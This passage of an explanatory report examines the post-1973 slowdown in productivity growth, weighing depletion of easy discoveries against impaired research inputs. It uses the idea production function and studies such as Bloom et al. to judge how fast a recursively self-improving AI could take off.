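# Why technological progress slowed after the 1970s, and what the cause implies for a hard take-off of AI

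## The slowdown, hard take-off and the two kinds of explanation

Productivity, which economists usually use to measure technological progress, has grown more slowly in rich countries since about 1973 than it did in the half century before. By some measures, science and invention have grown more slowly too. In this report, "the slowdown" refers to this lower growth. Demski and Ravid, in an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, call the claim that progress has slowed the "stagnation hypothesis" and name the investor Peter Thiel and the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon among its promoters.

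There are two kinds of explanation for the slowdown. One is that the easy discoveries ran out. The other is that people and institutions became less able to make discoveries, perhaps because lead harmed children's brains, education changed for the worse, or the world wars killed and uprooted people who would have become scientists. Which explanation is right bears on whether machines that can do research would improve themselves very fast.

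The slowdown bears on a hard take-off because the number of researchers kept rising while progress slowed. *Scientific stagnation*, a collection of notes on the subject, quotes a calculation by the economist Benjamin Jones for the United States. Over the twentieth century, the number of workers whose job was to produce knowledge grew about nineteenfold, while income per head, his stand-in for productivity, grew about sixfold. A research worker in 2000 therefore added roughly a third as much to the country's productivity as one in 1900 did. Jones assumed steady growth of 1.8% a year, so accounting for the slowdown would make the fraction smaller.

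Even the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), a leading defender of explosive AI progress, doubts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the yearly output of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years. If many times more human minds produced no extra progress, a building full of artificial ones might not either, perhaps because extra intelligence adds little.

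That inference is reasonable if discoveries themselves got harder. It is much weaker if the researchers got worse.

### From Good's explosion to hard take-off

The idea of explosive AI progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

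Good's "unquestionably" skips the hard question of how much a clever machine can improve its successor. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, pointed out that Good's argument requires a given increase in intelligence to yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each step yields less than the one before, the process may peter out.

Yudkowsky calls the quantity at issue the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its thinking power to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more thinking power. He compares this to a pile of uranium, where each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The number k is how many new neutrons one neutron leads to on average. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The first working pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a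 k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the length of each cycle matters as well as the size of the return. An AI that rewrites its own code has a shorter cycle than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

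He then sketches three cases:

- In the "fizzle", returns fall below one. Many problems in computer science demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts in an amount of work w gets back only something like the logarithm of w. With w at 1,000 the first round yields 6.908. Feeding that back in raises the yield to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. A machine copy of the mathematician John von Neumann would do less interesting work than the original, because the low-hanging fruit has gone.
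- In the "combustion", returns sit at about one, as they seem to in the world economy, and AI raises growth by degrees.
- In the "explosion", returns are well above one and come back quickly.

A hard take-off is a hypothesized explosion in AI ability, in which AI that can improve AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to months. Writers differ slightly on how fast a take-off must be to count as hard. In a 2008 exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky took "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By 2013 he was less definite and said that reaching superintelligence might take anything from seconds to years.

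A soft take-off makes the same progress as a hard one, but over years or decades, slowly enough for people and governments to respond. It could still be fast by ordinary standards. Hanson, whose views Yudkowsky has in mind for the combustion case, expected a world economy that doubles every month to every year, compared with about every fifteen years now. He objected mainly to the idea that a hard take-off would be local, with one project pulling away from everyone else, because he thought most innovation consists of many small gains that leak from one firm to another. The slowdown is relevant to how fast a take-off would be, but has little bearing on whether it would be local.

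### Measuring technology

Using history in the argument requires a measure of technology. The level of technology is roughly how much a society's knowledge lets it produce from given people and equipment. Nobody can observe that directly, so the usual proxy is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery makes 5% more bread than last year with the same bakers, hours and ovens, its TFP has risen by 5%.

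TFP is the part of a rise in output that economists don't attribute to more work or more equipment. It includes better recipes, but also better management, better laws and measurement errors.

Measured TFP can also include changes in human capital, meaning the health, skills and knowledge that make people productive. Statisticians often adjust labour figures for years of schooling, but much less often for health or ability. A generation of workers harmed by lead could therefore lower measured TFP even if research was as productive as before. This means a fall in TFP growth need not reflect a fall in discovery.

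Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by effective research input. The Jones figure above instead measures absolute additions to productivity per worker, which fell to about 32% of their earlier level. Over the same century, growth stayed at 1.8% while the research workforce rose nineteenfold, so if every research worker is counted as equally effective, research productivity fell to one nineteenth of its earlier level, or about 5%. The two figures differ because adding 1% to a high level of technology is a bigger addition than adding 1% to a low one.

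In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable consensus that a constant supply of research effort does not bring constant progress, "measured in a particular way". Economists who agree on this can still disagree about the cause.

### The idea production function

A single equation, which economists call the idea production function, holds most of what is in dispute:

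growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. S is effective research input, the number of researchers adjusted for their ability, training and tools. The two exponents determine the shape of the relationship, and the constant α (alpha) only sets its scale.

λ (lambda) governs how much faster progress goes when research input rises. At λ = 1, twice the input gives twice the growth. At λ = 0.5 it gives only 41% more, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results. When Yudkowsky said in a 2011 debate with Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky include in their book, that twice as many researchers get you twice as many papers and nothing like twice as much progress, he was in effect claiming that λ is low for human science.

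β (beta) governs how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances. At β = 0 the same team delivers the same percentage growth for ever. At β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that the team can deliver, and at β = 2 it cuts that growth to a quarter.

Suppose a country has 100 researchers, its technology grows at 2% a year, and λ equals 1. Some decades later, its technology has doubled, it employs 200 researchers, and growth has dropped to 1% a year. At least three explanations fit these numbers.

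| Story | Researchers | Effective research input (S) | β | Growth now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries got much harder | 200 | 200 | 2 | 2% × 2 ÷ 4 = 1% |
| Some of each | 200 | 100 | 1 | 2% × 1 ÷ 2 = 1% |
| Researchers got much worse | 200 | 50 | 0 | 2% × ½ ÷ 1 = 1% |

In the top row, researchers are as good as ever but the problems are four times as hard, while in the bottom row the problems are no harder but each researcher achieves a quarter of what a predecessor did. Growth and headcount are identical in all three rows. Other combinations are possible if λ can vary. For example, with all 200 researchers fully effective, a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.5 also give exactly 1%. Growth figures alone can't distinguish these explanations, so we need outside evidence about when each supposed cause operated, how large it was and which countries it affected.

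The same equation links the record of human research to take-off. Suppose AI does all the research, and that effective research input, S, grows in proportion to technology, A, because better technology means more and better AI. Replacing S with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each advance therefore speeds up the next if the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1, and slows it if r is below 1.

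If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady exponential rate. In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that a soft take-off needs this kind of coincidence. Once an AI's improvements feed into its own ability to improve, he wrote, the process should either die out quickly or run away, and only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would carry it through the "soft-takeoff keyhole". In this equation, at least, r can be slightly above or below 1 without growth quickly dying out or exploding. With λ at 1 and β at 1.1, technology has to double ten times, a thousandfold increase, before the growth rate falls by half. With β at 0.9, the growth rate doubles over the same stretch. The argument for a hard take-off therefore needs r to be comfortably above 1. It also needs the cycle of improvement to be short, which r does not determine, so growth could accelerate and still take decades.

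### Depletion and impaired inputs

The first kind of explanation is depletion, also called the "low-hanging fruit" explanation. People make the easiest discoveries first, so each further advance takes more effort than the last. In the equation, depletion means a large β. The burden of knowledge, which is the amount a researcher must learn before reaching the frontier of a field, belongs to this kind of explanation too, because it grows with A and so also makes β larger.

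The second kind consists of impaired-input explanations, in which the minds, training or effort applied to discovery got worse or grew more slowly, while discoveries themselves got no harder. These explanations work through S. Childhood lead exposure would lower the ability of whole birth cohorts, and the harm would reach research decades later, when those children were old enough to do it. Worse education would leave new researchers less prepared or lead universities to pick the wrong people. The world wars could act on S in two opposite ways. They killed, displaced or interrupted people who would otherwise have made discoveries, but they also drove governments to put far more money and talent into research, and a temporary surge like that makes the following years look slow by comparison.

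The two kinds of explanation can both be true, as in the middle row of the table, and the real answer is probably a mix. The implications for AI depend on how much each contributes. β describes the discoveries that remain to be made, and a machine looking for them may well run into the same difficulty that human researchers did. Damage to S is damage to particular people, from causes such as childhood lead exposure or a doctorate interrupted by war, which an AI does not go through. The made-up country shows how much this difference can matter, since its history is compatible with both an r of one half, which points to a fizzle, and an r far above 1. Even a large β estimated from human research might not fully apply to AI. Part of it may come from the burden of knowledge, which weighs heavily on people, who must each spend years learning a field, and perhaps much less on software that can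 copy what another program has learned. Yudkowsky puts most of the blame on the bureaucracy and habits of human science, which he would not expect a single AI to share.

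## How large the slowdown is and when it began

Robert Gordon estimates in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that American TFP grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only 0.57% a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03% a year in the decade to 2004, as businesses took up computers and the internet, then fell to 0.40% in the decade to 2014. Over those 44 years, it averaged about 1.25 percentage points a year below the earlier pace. Because that gap compounds, the same labour and capital would have produced about 70% more in 2014 if the earlier pace had lasted.

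Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, followed a similar course. It grew by about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), a San Francisco Fed briefing, puts growth at 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004 and 1.5% from 2005 to 2022.

The official American figures for recent decades are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). They cover private business outside farming, so they don't match Gordon's exactly.

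| Period | TFP growth a year | Growth of output per hour a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 2024 alone | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2025 alone | 0.8% | 2.2% |

Output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, slightly above the 2.2% average since 1947. From these figures alone, the slowdown might seem to be over.

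TFP gives less reason than output per hour to think that fast growth has returned. Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment, and American firms have been spending heavily on AI and data centres. TFP adjusts for that extra equipment. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applied a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of fast and slow growth. Using output per hour, the model gave a 57% probability that the economy was in a fast period at the end of 2025, compared with 21% using TFP.

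The same bank found that the 1990s revival looked much like this at the start. Output per hour began growing faster than TFP in about mid-1996, but a model given data only up to 1997 would not have shown with confidence that a period of fast growth had begun. So a second revival may already be under way, but it's too early to know.

In the early 2010s, people often spoke of forty years of slow progress. Measured from 1973, the slowdown has now lasted more than fifty years, with a revival of about nine years in the middle.

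The year 1973 is partly a convention. Gordon divides his figures at 1970, while Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Jon Samuels, in a chapter of *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* (ed. Lindsey, 2015), divide theirs at the 1973 energy crisis. Expensive oil may help explain the timing, and it probably made the first years worse, but productivity growth stayed low for another decade after oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s.

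### Western Europe and Japan

Productivity growth also slowed in other rich countries, from a higher starting rate. Output per hour in Western Europe grew by roughly 5% a year from 1950 to 1973, then by about half that until the mid-1990s. In Japan, growth fell from nearly 8% to about 3%.

Much of the slowdown in Europe and Japan was bound to happen. After the war, they were rebuilding and adopting methods that American firms already used. A country that copies can grow faster than one that has to invent, but it loses that advantage as it catches up. How much growth slowed there is therefore little evidence of how much discovery slowed.

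The shared timing is more useful, because it counts against causes peculiar to one country, such as a change in American schools. But rich countries use much the same technology, so a slowdown in invention in the United States alone would affect the others. Their slowdowns are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that TFP growth in the euro area has slowed since the late 1990s, when American productivity growth was speeding up. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019) finds that growth in GDP per head has recently declined in the United States, Germany and Britain.

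### What goes into TFP

The 2025 figures illustrate how statisticians compute TFP. Output in American private business rose by 2.6%. Capital, which includes software and past research as well as machines and buildings, rose by 2.7%. Labour rose by 1.1%, of which 0.4 points came from more hours worked and most of the rest from a more skilled workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights capital and labour by their shares of total costs, so combined inputs rose by 1.7%. Dividing the output index by the input index gives TFP growth of 0.8% (the figures here are rounded).

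To adjust for skill, the Bureau sorts hours by workers' age, education and sex, and gives more weight to groups with higher wages. If more people finish university, the Bureau therefore records more labour input, not more TFP. It has no measure of ability, so harm from lead or poor teaching would still lower measured TFP.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that TFP reflects returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses, as well as technology and efficiency. Over short periods it also depends on how intensively firms use their staff and machines. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) estimates that TFP rose by 1.1% in the year to mid-2026, but fell by 0.42% once adjusted for this intensity. A single year's TFP is therefore a poor guide to technology. Averages over decades are much better because swings in intensity mostly cancel out.

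TFP also counts inventions only when people use them. Cowen and Southwood give the example of Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine of 1485, which had essentially no effect on the economy, whereas a heavier plough transformed farming in northern Europe. Use can lag discovery by decades. A fall in TFP growth around 1973 might therefore reflect weaker discovery in the 1950s or 1960s, so a start some years before 1973 is not enough reason to reject a proposed cause. A start well after 1973 is a stronger objection.

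### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

Technological progress may not have slowed at all, and the statistics may be missing the gains. The best-known version of this argument concerns free digital goods. In their chapter of the Lindsey collection, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out that people get search engines, video calls and social networks for free. GDP counts goods at the prices people pay, so a free service adds almost nothing to it, however much people value it.

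This is true, but it doesn't explain the slowdown. For one thing, growth had been slow for about twenty years before most people had heard of the web, and it sped up just as the web spread.

Gordon replies that statisticians undercounted earlier inventions too. The price of an electric lamp didn't include the value to a family of getting rid of smoky oil lamps, and national output statistics never recorded the full value of running water or of children surviving infections that used to kill them. In talks, he has asked audiences whether they would rather have indoor plumbing or a smartphone. Undercounting can explain a slowdown only if the statistics miss more value than they used to, and it isn't at all clear that they do.

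The missing output would also have to be very large. If output per hour had really kept growing at 3.3% a year after 2004, instead of the measured 1.5%, American businesses would have been producing about 37% more per hour by 2022 than the statistics recorded. It's hard to believe that free apps are worth more than a third of everything else businesses produce.

The slowdown may be worse than official figures show, because GDP leaves out cooking, cleaning and childcare done at home but counts the paid work that replaced them. Cowen and Southwood report that household services were worth about 37% of GDP in 1965 and about 23% in 2017. Including them would lower growth over that period by about 0.2 percentage points a year. But GDP has also missed improvements in air and water quality since the 1960s, and counting those would make the slowdown look smaller.

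Two other contributors to the collection, Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth, are more open to mismeasurement as an explanation. They think that spreading production across many countries may have made output harder to count and hidden some innovation. This could matter for the years after 2000, but it is a less likely explanation for the 1970s.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

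Economists normally assume that technology grows exponentially, by a steady percentage each year, so they see a falling percentage as a slowdown. Philippon accepts the data but disputes this interpretation, arguing that TFP grows by a steady *amount*.

If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, he estimates that it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. In 1948 that was growth of 2.45%. By 1987 TFP had roughly doubled, so the same gain was growth of only about 1.2%, and by 2007 it was about 1%. The falling percentage therefore doesn't mean that the yearly gains have shrunk.

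To test this, Philippon imagined two forecasters in 1983 who know only the TFP figures since the Second World War. One assumes that TFP will grow by a constant percentage each year through 2019 (the exponential model), and the other assumes that it will grow by a constant amount (the additive model). The exponential forecast ends up far too high, while the additive forecast stays close to what happened. He then used data for 23 countries going back to 1890. The additive model predicted TFP better for every country, and the exponential model's errors at a ten-year horizon were 30% to 60% larger.

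*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares the two models with a formal Bayesian test, which raises or lowers the probability of each model according to how well it forecasts. The American data up to 1960 could not separate them. By 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to one, even if the test began with a strong presumption against it. This is good evidence against growth at a constant percentage, but weaker evidence for growth by exactly constant amounts, because the test compared only two models and the paper concedes that one with slightly accelerating growth might pass as well.

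If Philippon is right, the search for something that broke in 1973 is a mistake. There are three reasons not to give it up.

With constant steps, percentage growth should decline smoothly, averaging about 1.9% a year from 1947 to 1973, 1.3% from then to 1995, and 1.1% from 1995 to 2004. Actual growth dropped quickly and later rose again. Philippon acknowledges departures from his linear trend that last for some years. The trend explains why growth is lower today than in the 1950s, but the slump of the 1970s and the revival of the 1990s need separate explanations.

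The steps look constant in series that count hours of work without adjusting for education, but in a series that does adjust, Philippon finds some slowing in the later years, even by his own additive standard. So part of the apparently steady progress came from sending more people to school for longer, which can't go on for ever.

The most important reason is that the number of researchers grew. In the idea production function, constant research effort produces constant steps if β equals 1. If many more researchers produce the same step each year, each produces less, so either β is above 1 or researchers have become less effective. Jones and colleagues themselves call it a puzzle that TFP growth has not risen with measured research effort. The additive model removes the break in 1973 but does not explain the fall in output per researcher.

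This model doesn't support a hard take-off either, because with β at 1, the returns ratio r equals λ, which is below 1 if researchers duplicate any of each other's work.

The additive model does have one large break, an upward one around 1930. Jones and colleagues estimate that the amount added each year more than tripled between the early 1930s and 1950, as industry adopted electricity and other new technologies on a large scale. They estimate no comparable jump since, even from computers. So perhaps the four decades before 1973 were the unusual period, rather than the years after. Explaining the slowdown might then mean explaining why progress was so fast in the middle of the century.

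### Smaller families and more services

The economist Dietrich Vollrath argues in his book *Fully Grown* that slower growth is mostly a result of success. GDP per head in the United States grew by 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century and by 1.00% in the first twenty years of the twenty-first. Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, sets out how Vollrath divides up the missing 1.25 points:

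- 0.80 points come from slower growth in human capital. The workforce got older, people worked fewer hours, education levelled off and, above all, there were fewer workers per head of population, because families had chosen to have fewer children.
- 0.20 points come from a shift in spending from goods to services.
- 0.15 points come from less movement of workers and business between firms.
- 0.10 points come from people moving house less often, and so less often to places where they would produce more.

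When people spend a larger share of their money on services, average TFP growth can fall even if it doesn't slow in any sector. Suppose TFP grows by 2% a year in goods and 0.5% in services. If people spend 60% of their money on goods and the rest on services, the average is 1.4%. If they become richer and spend 60% on services instead, it drops to 1.1%. Productivity tends to grow slowly in services because customers are often paying for someone's attention, and a childminder, for example, can't easily supply more of it per hour.

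Vollrath's account is persuasive about the period it covers, which begins in 2000, but it explains much less of the slowdown in 1973. A fall in the number of workers per head lowers GDP per head, but it doesn't lower output per hour or TFP, because both already allow for the amount of work done. In the 1970s the number of workers per head was rising, as the large generation born after the war grew up and more women took paid jobs. That leaves services, firms and house moves, which together account for 0.45 points, as possible causes of slower TFP growth. The shift to services was too gradual to cause a sudden fall by itself.

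Baily and Bosworth suggest a related explanation that fits the dates better. They speculate that, starting in the 1960s and 1970s, the most dynamic American industries needed fewer new workers, and a growing share of the workforce ended up in low-productivity jobs. If so, average productivity growth could slow without any decline in discovery.

### Technologies that kept improving

Progress in some technologies never slowed. Stephen Oliner, another contributor to the collection, found in the mid-2010s that chipmakers were still doubling the number of components on a chip faster than they had in the early 1990s, and that performance-adjusted chip prices were still falling rapidly. American maize yields have risen by a fairly steady number of bushels per acre each year since the 1950s, the same pattern of constant absolute gains that Philippon found.

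Whether a technology seems to have stalled can depend on what one measures. Airliners are no faster than they were fifty years ago, but Clancy points out that they burn less fuel, make less noise and crash less often.

These examples rule out a general failure of invention, but they don't show that the average rate of progress held up. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels found that the industries making information technology accounted for only 2.5% of American output after the war but for the bulk of TFP growth since the 1970s. An industry that size adds only about 0.4 points to national growth when it improves by 15% a year. If a contribution that small made up most of TFP growth, progress in nearly everything else must have been very slow. It is also easy to find technologies that kept improving if one looks for them, and sustaining a steady rate of improvement may have taken ever more researchers.

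### The facts a cause must fit

The evidence supports a real slowdown, though one of uncertain size and with a less exact starting date than the usual "since 1973" implies. Any proposed cause has to be consistent with four facts:

- **It began around 1973.** Within a few years, American TFP growth fell by about two-thirds. A cause that acts slowly, such as a gradual change in the quality of researchers, has to explain why the fall was so quick. Harm to children has to come early enough for those children to have been at work by then.
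- **Many rich countries slowed at about the same time.** Purely American causes are therefore doubtful, unless the damage spread through shared technology. A cause whose strength varied from country to country, as lead exposure and wartime losses did, ought to have left larger effects where it was stronger.
- **American growth revived between about 1995 and 2004.** A fixed stock of ideas that only runs down can't produce a revival, so depletion needs new technologies that open up new ideas. Permanent damage to a generation has the same difficulty unless something else made up for it. The euro area had no such revival, although its firms could buy the same computers.
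- **The number of researchers rose throughout.** A shortage of people doing research can't be the explanation, though more of their effort may have gone into things that do little for productivity.

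## Depletion of easy discoveries

Depletion easily explains how growth could fall while the number of researchers rose, since the additional researchers may do no more than keep up with harder problems. It has more difficulty explaining why growth fell quickly around 1973, because easy discoveries should run out gradually.

### Gains that come only once

Tyler Cowen popularised the argument in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had lived for generations on "low-hanging fruit" and had used up most of it by about 1970. Until late in the nineteenth century, settlers could become much more productive just by moving to free land. Between about 1880 and 1940, engineers turned new science into powerful machines such as cars, aeroplanes and electric motors. The country also had many clever children who had never been to high school. About 6% of young Americans finished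 high school in 1900, compared with about 60% in 1960. Educating a bright child who would otherwise have left school at twelve brings a large gain, but a country can't repeat that gain once nearly everyone goes to school.

Only the machines in Cowen's list are discoveries. Free land ran out around 1890, much too early to explain a slowdown in 1973. Schooling makes workers more skilled, but statisticians try to exclude that from TFP. So if the list is to explain slower TFP growth, the machines have to account for most of it. Cowen expected new easy gains to appear eventually, and in 2024 he partly reconsidered his explanation because of evidence about workers born after 1947.

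Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* traces the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century to inventions made mostly between about 1870 and 1900. They include electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, running water and sewers, the telephone, and modern chemicals and drugs. It took until about 1970 for people to work out their uses and spread them through the country. Cars needed motorways, for example, and electricity made air conditioning possible.

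Gordon's main claim is that much of this progress could happen only once. He notes that in 1885 a typical housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year to carry 35 tons of water. Piped water eliminated that walk, and no later improvement in plumbing could eliminate it again. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, then stopped getting faster. He thinks computers raised growth only briefly, between the mid-1990s and 2004, because they transformed a narrower part of life, mainly communication, entertainment and office work.

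Gordon's argument is persuasive about the past, but much weaker as a claim that nothing comparable remains. One-time gains are easy to recognize only after someone has made them, and nobody in 1870 could have listed the ones Gordon identifies. He also describes how much people gained from using inventions, and we can't tell from that alone whether inventions became harder to find.

### Fishing out

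Economists who model the difficulty of discovery often compare it to fishing in a pond. The crew catches the big, slow fish first, so the same effort yields less each year.

The standard model of the early 1990s did not include this effect. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer assumed, partly for mathematical convenience, that a fixed number of researchers would produce the same percentage growth forever. In the idea production function, this means that β is 0. In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that this assumption did not fit the American record. The number of scientists and engineers in research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. If Romer's assumption were right, growth should have become about five times as fast, but it had not. Jones therefore allowed β to be greater than 0.

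In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum offered a reason why β might be positive. Suppose research is like drawing techniques at random from an enormous urn, and a new technique is useful only if it beats the best one so far. The tenth draw has a one in ten chance of being the best yet, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. Improvements become rarer because the standard to beat keeps rising, even though the researchers are as good as ever and the urn is nowhere near empty. To keep finding improvements at a steady rate, researchers have to make exponentially more draws.

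In this model, β depends on how quickly techniques become rarer as they become more productive. If techniques that are twice as productive are eight times as rare, each doubling of technology makes the next improvement eight times as hard to find. Since eight is two cubed, β is 3.

Paul Segerstrom's 1998 model reaches a similar result in a different way. Each improvement raises a product's quality by the same percentage but takes more research than the one before. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows that this is essentially the same equation as before.

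He also explains that if β is between 0 and 1, old discoveries still help with new ones, so a fixed team adds more to technology each year in absolute terms, although its percentage contribution shrinks. If β is above 1, even the absolute additions get smaller, which is the case that really resembles an overfished pond.

### Measuring research productivity

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which has the same title as Clancy's OECD review. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy ranks the 2020 paper among the most influential of its decade on the economics of innovation.

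They divide the growth rate of a technology by the effective research input behind it. If β is 0 and λ is 1, the result should stay constant. They estimate research input by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the budget could have hired. If a company's research budget rises from $10 million to $40 million while the wage rises from $50,000 to $100,000, its research input rises from 200 people to 400. Spending on laboratory equipment counts as if it had paid for more researchers.

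Computer chips are the clearest case, and the calculation takes four steps.

1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. That is steady growth of about 35% a year.
2. Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of chipmakers and their suppliers, including old firms such as Fairchild, and divided by the wage. The total rose by a factor of 18.
3. Growth stayed the same while research input became 18 times as large, so research productivity fell to one eighteenth. That is a fall of 6.8% a year, which halves research productivity about every ten years.
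4. Over the 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times and research productivity halved about four times. There was roughly one halving for every five doublings, so β was about 0.2.

The last step assumes that λ is 1. If researchers duplicated so much of each other's work that λ was 0.5, the same data would give a β of 0.1.

The size of the fall depends on which research is counted and how progress is measured. Many chip firms also do research unrelated to chips, and excluding it reduces the fall from 18-fold to 8-fold. Counting only Intel's research raises it to 347-fold. If progress is measured by the chip industry's TFP instead of the number of transistors, the fall is between 5-fold and 13-fold. Every version shows a large decline, but the 18-fold figure is not exact.

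Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for crops, diseases, companies and the whole American economy.

| Field | Research input rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Maize seed, 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybean seed, 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Cotton seed, 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| Cancer, counting clinical trials | 14 | 5 |
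| Heart disease, counting clinical trials | 24 | 25 |
| Listed companies followed for four decades | 14 | 40 |
| United States economy, 1930s–2000s | more than 20 | 41 |

For crops, progress means percentage growth in yield per acre. The table includes only research on seeds. Adding research on pesticides and other crop protection makes the falls much smaller, and turns cotton's into a rise. The results are unlikely to be explained by farmers moving onto worse land, which would hide the benefits of better seed. The acreage of some crops shrank, and land quality would have had to decline implausibly fast.

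In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by the years of life gained when fewer people die of a disease. They have no good data on research spending by disease, so they count scientific publications or clinical trials instead. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell almost 5-fold when measured by trials, but only 1.2-fold when measured by all publications. It also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, which does not fit a simple claim that discovery gets harder from the start.

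The company figures are the weakest evidence because they measure progress by growth in sales. Sales rise for many reasons besides research, and fast-growing companies usually slow down as they age. Data on American manufacturers show a smaller total fall, a little over 2-fold, though over a shorter period.

For the whole economy, progress is measured by growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Research productivity fell by about 5.1% a year, halving roughly every 13 years, so research input had to double in that time to keep TFP growth steady. TFP grew by an average of about 1.5% a year, so β, the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% rise in TFP, is 5.1 divided by 1.5, or about 3.4. Charles Jones puts it at about 3.

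Estimates of β are about 0.2 for chips, about 1 for the sales of listed companies, about 3 for the economy and about 7 for maize seed. β measures the fall in research productivity relative to the progress researchers made. Chips have the lowest β, even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's, because the fall was small relative to how much chips improved. Maize seed improved more slowly, and each gain made the next much harder to achieve.

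A β of about 3 also means that the number of researchers needed for each equal step in technology roughly quadruples every time technology doubles. That is a much worse outlook than a β of 1, which would let a constant number of researchers produce Philippon's constant yearly gains.

### Is a percentage the right yardstick?

These results depend on treating equal percentage gains as equal amounts of discovery, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper calls odd. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. Each doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones combined, so it's not surprising that later doublings took more people.

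Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that measured research productivity depends heavily on how an idea is defined. For the same chips and researchers, productivity fell 18-fold if an idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if it adds a fixed number. They also object that the measure changes between case studies, since medicine uses years of life while crops use percentages, even though crop yields rose by a steady number of bushels.

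Bloom and colleagues admit that their definition is a convenience and write that a more accurate title might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" That question, rather than whether people are running out of ideas, is the one that matters for the slowdown, because the slowdown is a fall in percentage growth.

Measuring research productivity by absolute gains instead of percentage growth removes the decline only for chips. Total factor productivity and crop yields rose by roughly constant amounts while research input multiplied, so research productivity in those cases fell by either measure.

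Bloom and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that bad measurement of progress explains the apparent fall in research productivity. Research input in their cases mostly grew by 5% to 7% a year, or doubled every 10 to 15 years. If research productivity had stayed constant, the true growth rate would have doubled just as often. An economy that grew by 2% a year in the 1930s would then have been growing by more than 40% a year by the 2000s, which nobody thinks happened.

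Measurement does affect the size of β, though. Guzey and colleagues point out that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip grew from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. TFP clearly leaves out some progress. If it understated growth by a steady one percentage point a year, the economy's β would be about 2 instead of 3.4.

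Research productivity would also fall if researchers got worse or companies took longer to put inventions to use, so these figures alone don't establish depletion.

### Growth depends on the growth of research

Even if discoveries get harder, progress need not slow down, because people can also get better at making them or hire more researchers. Growth depends on whether these gains make up for the added difficulty. The writer Jason Crawford makes this point against people who treat the Bloom paper as an explanation of the slowdown. Chips, for example, improved at the same rate for four decades while research productivity fell sharply.

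The idea production function makes the condition exact. Growth stays constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

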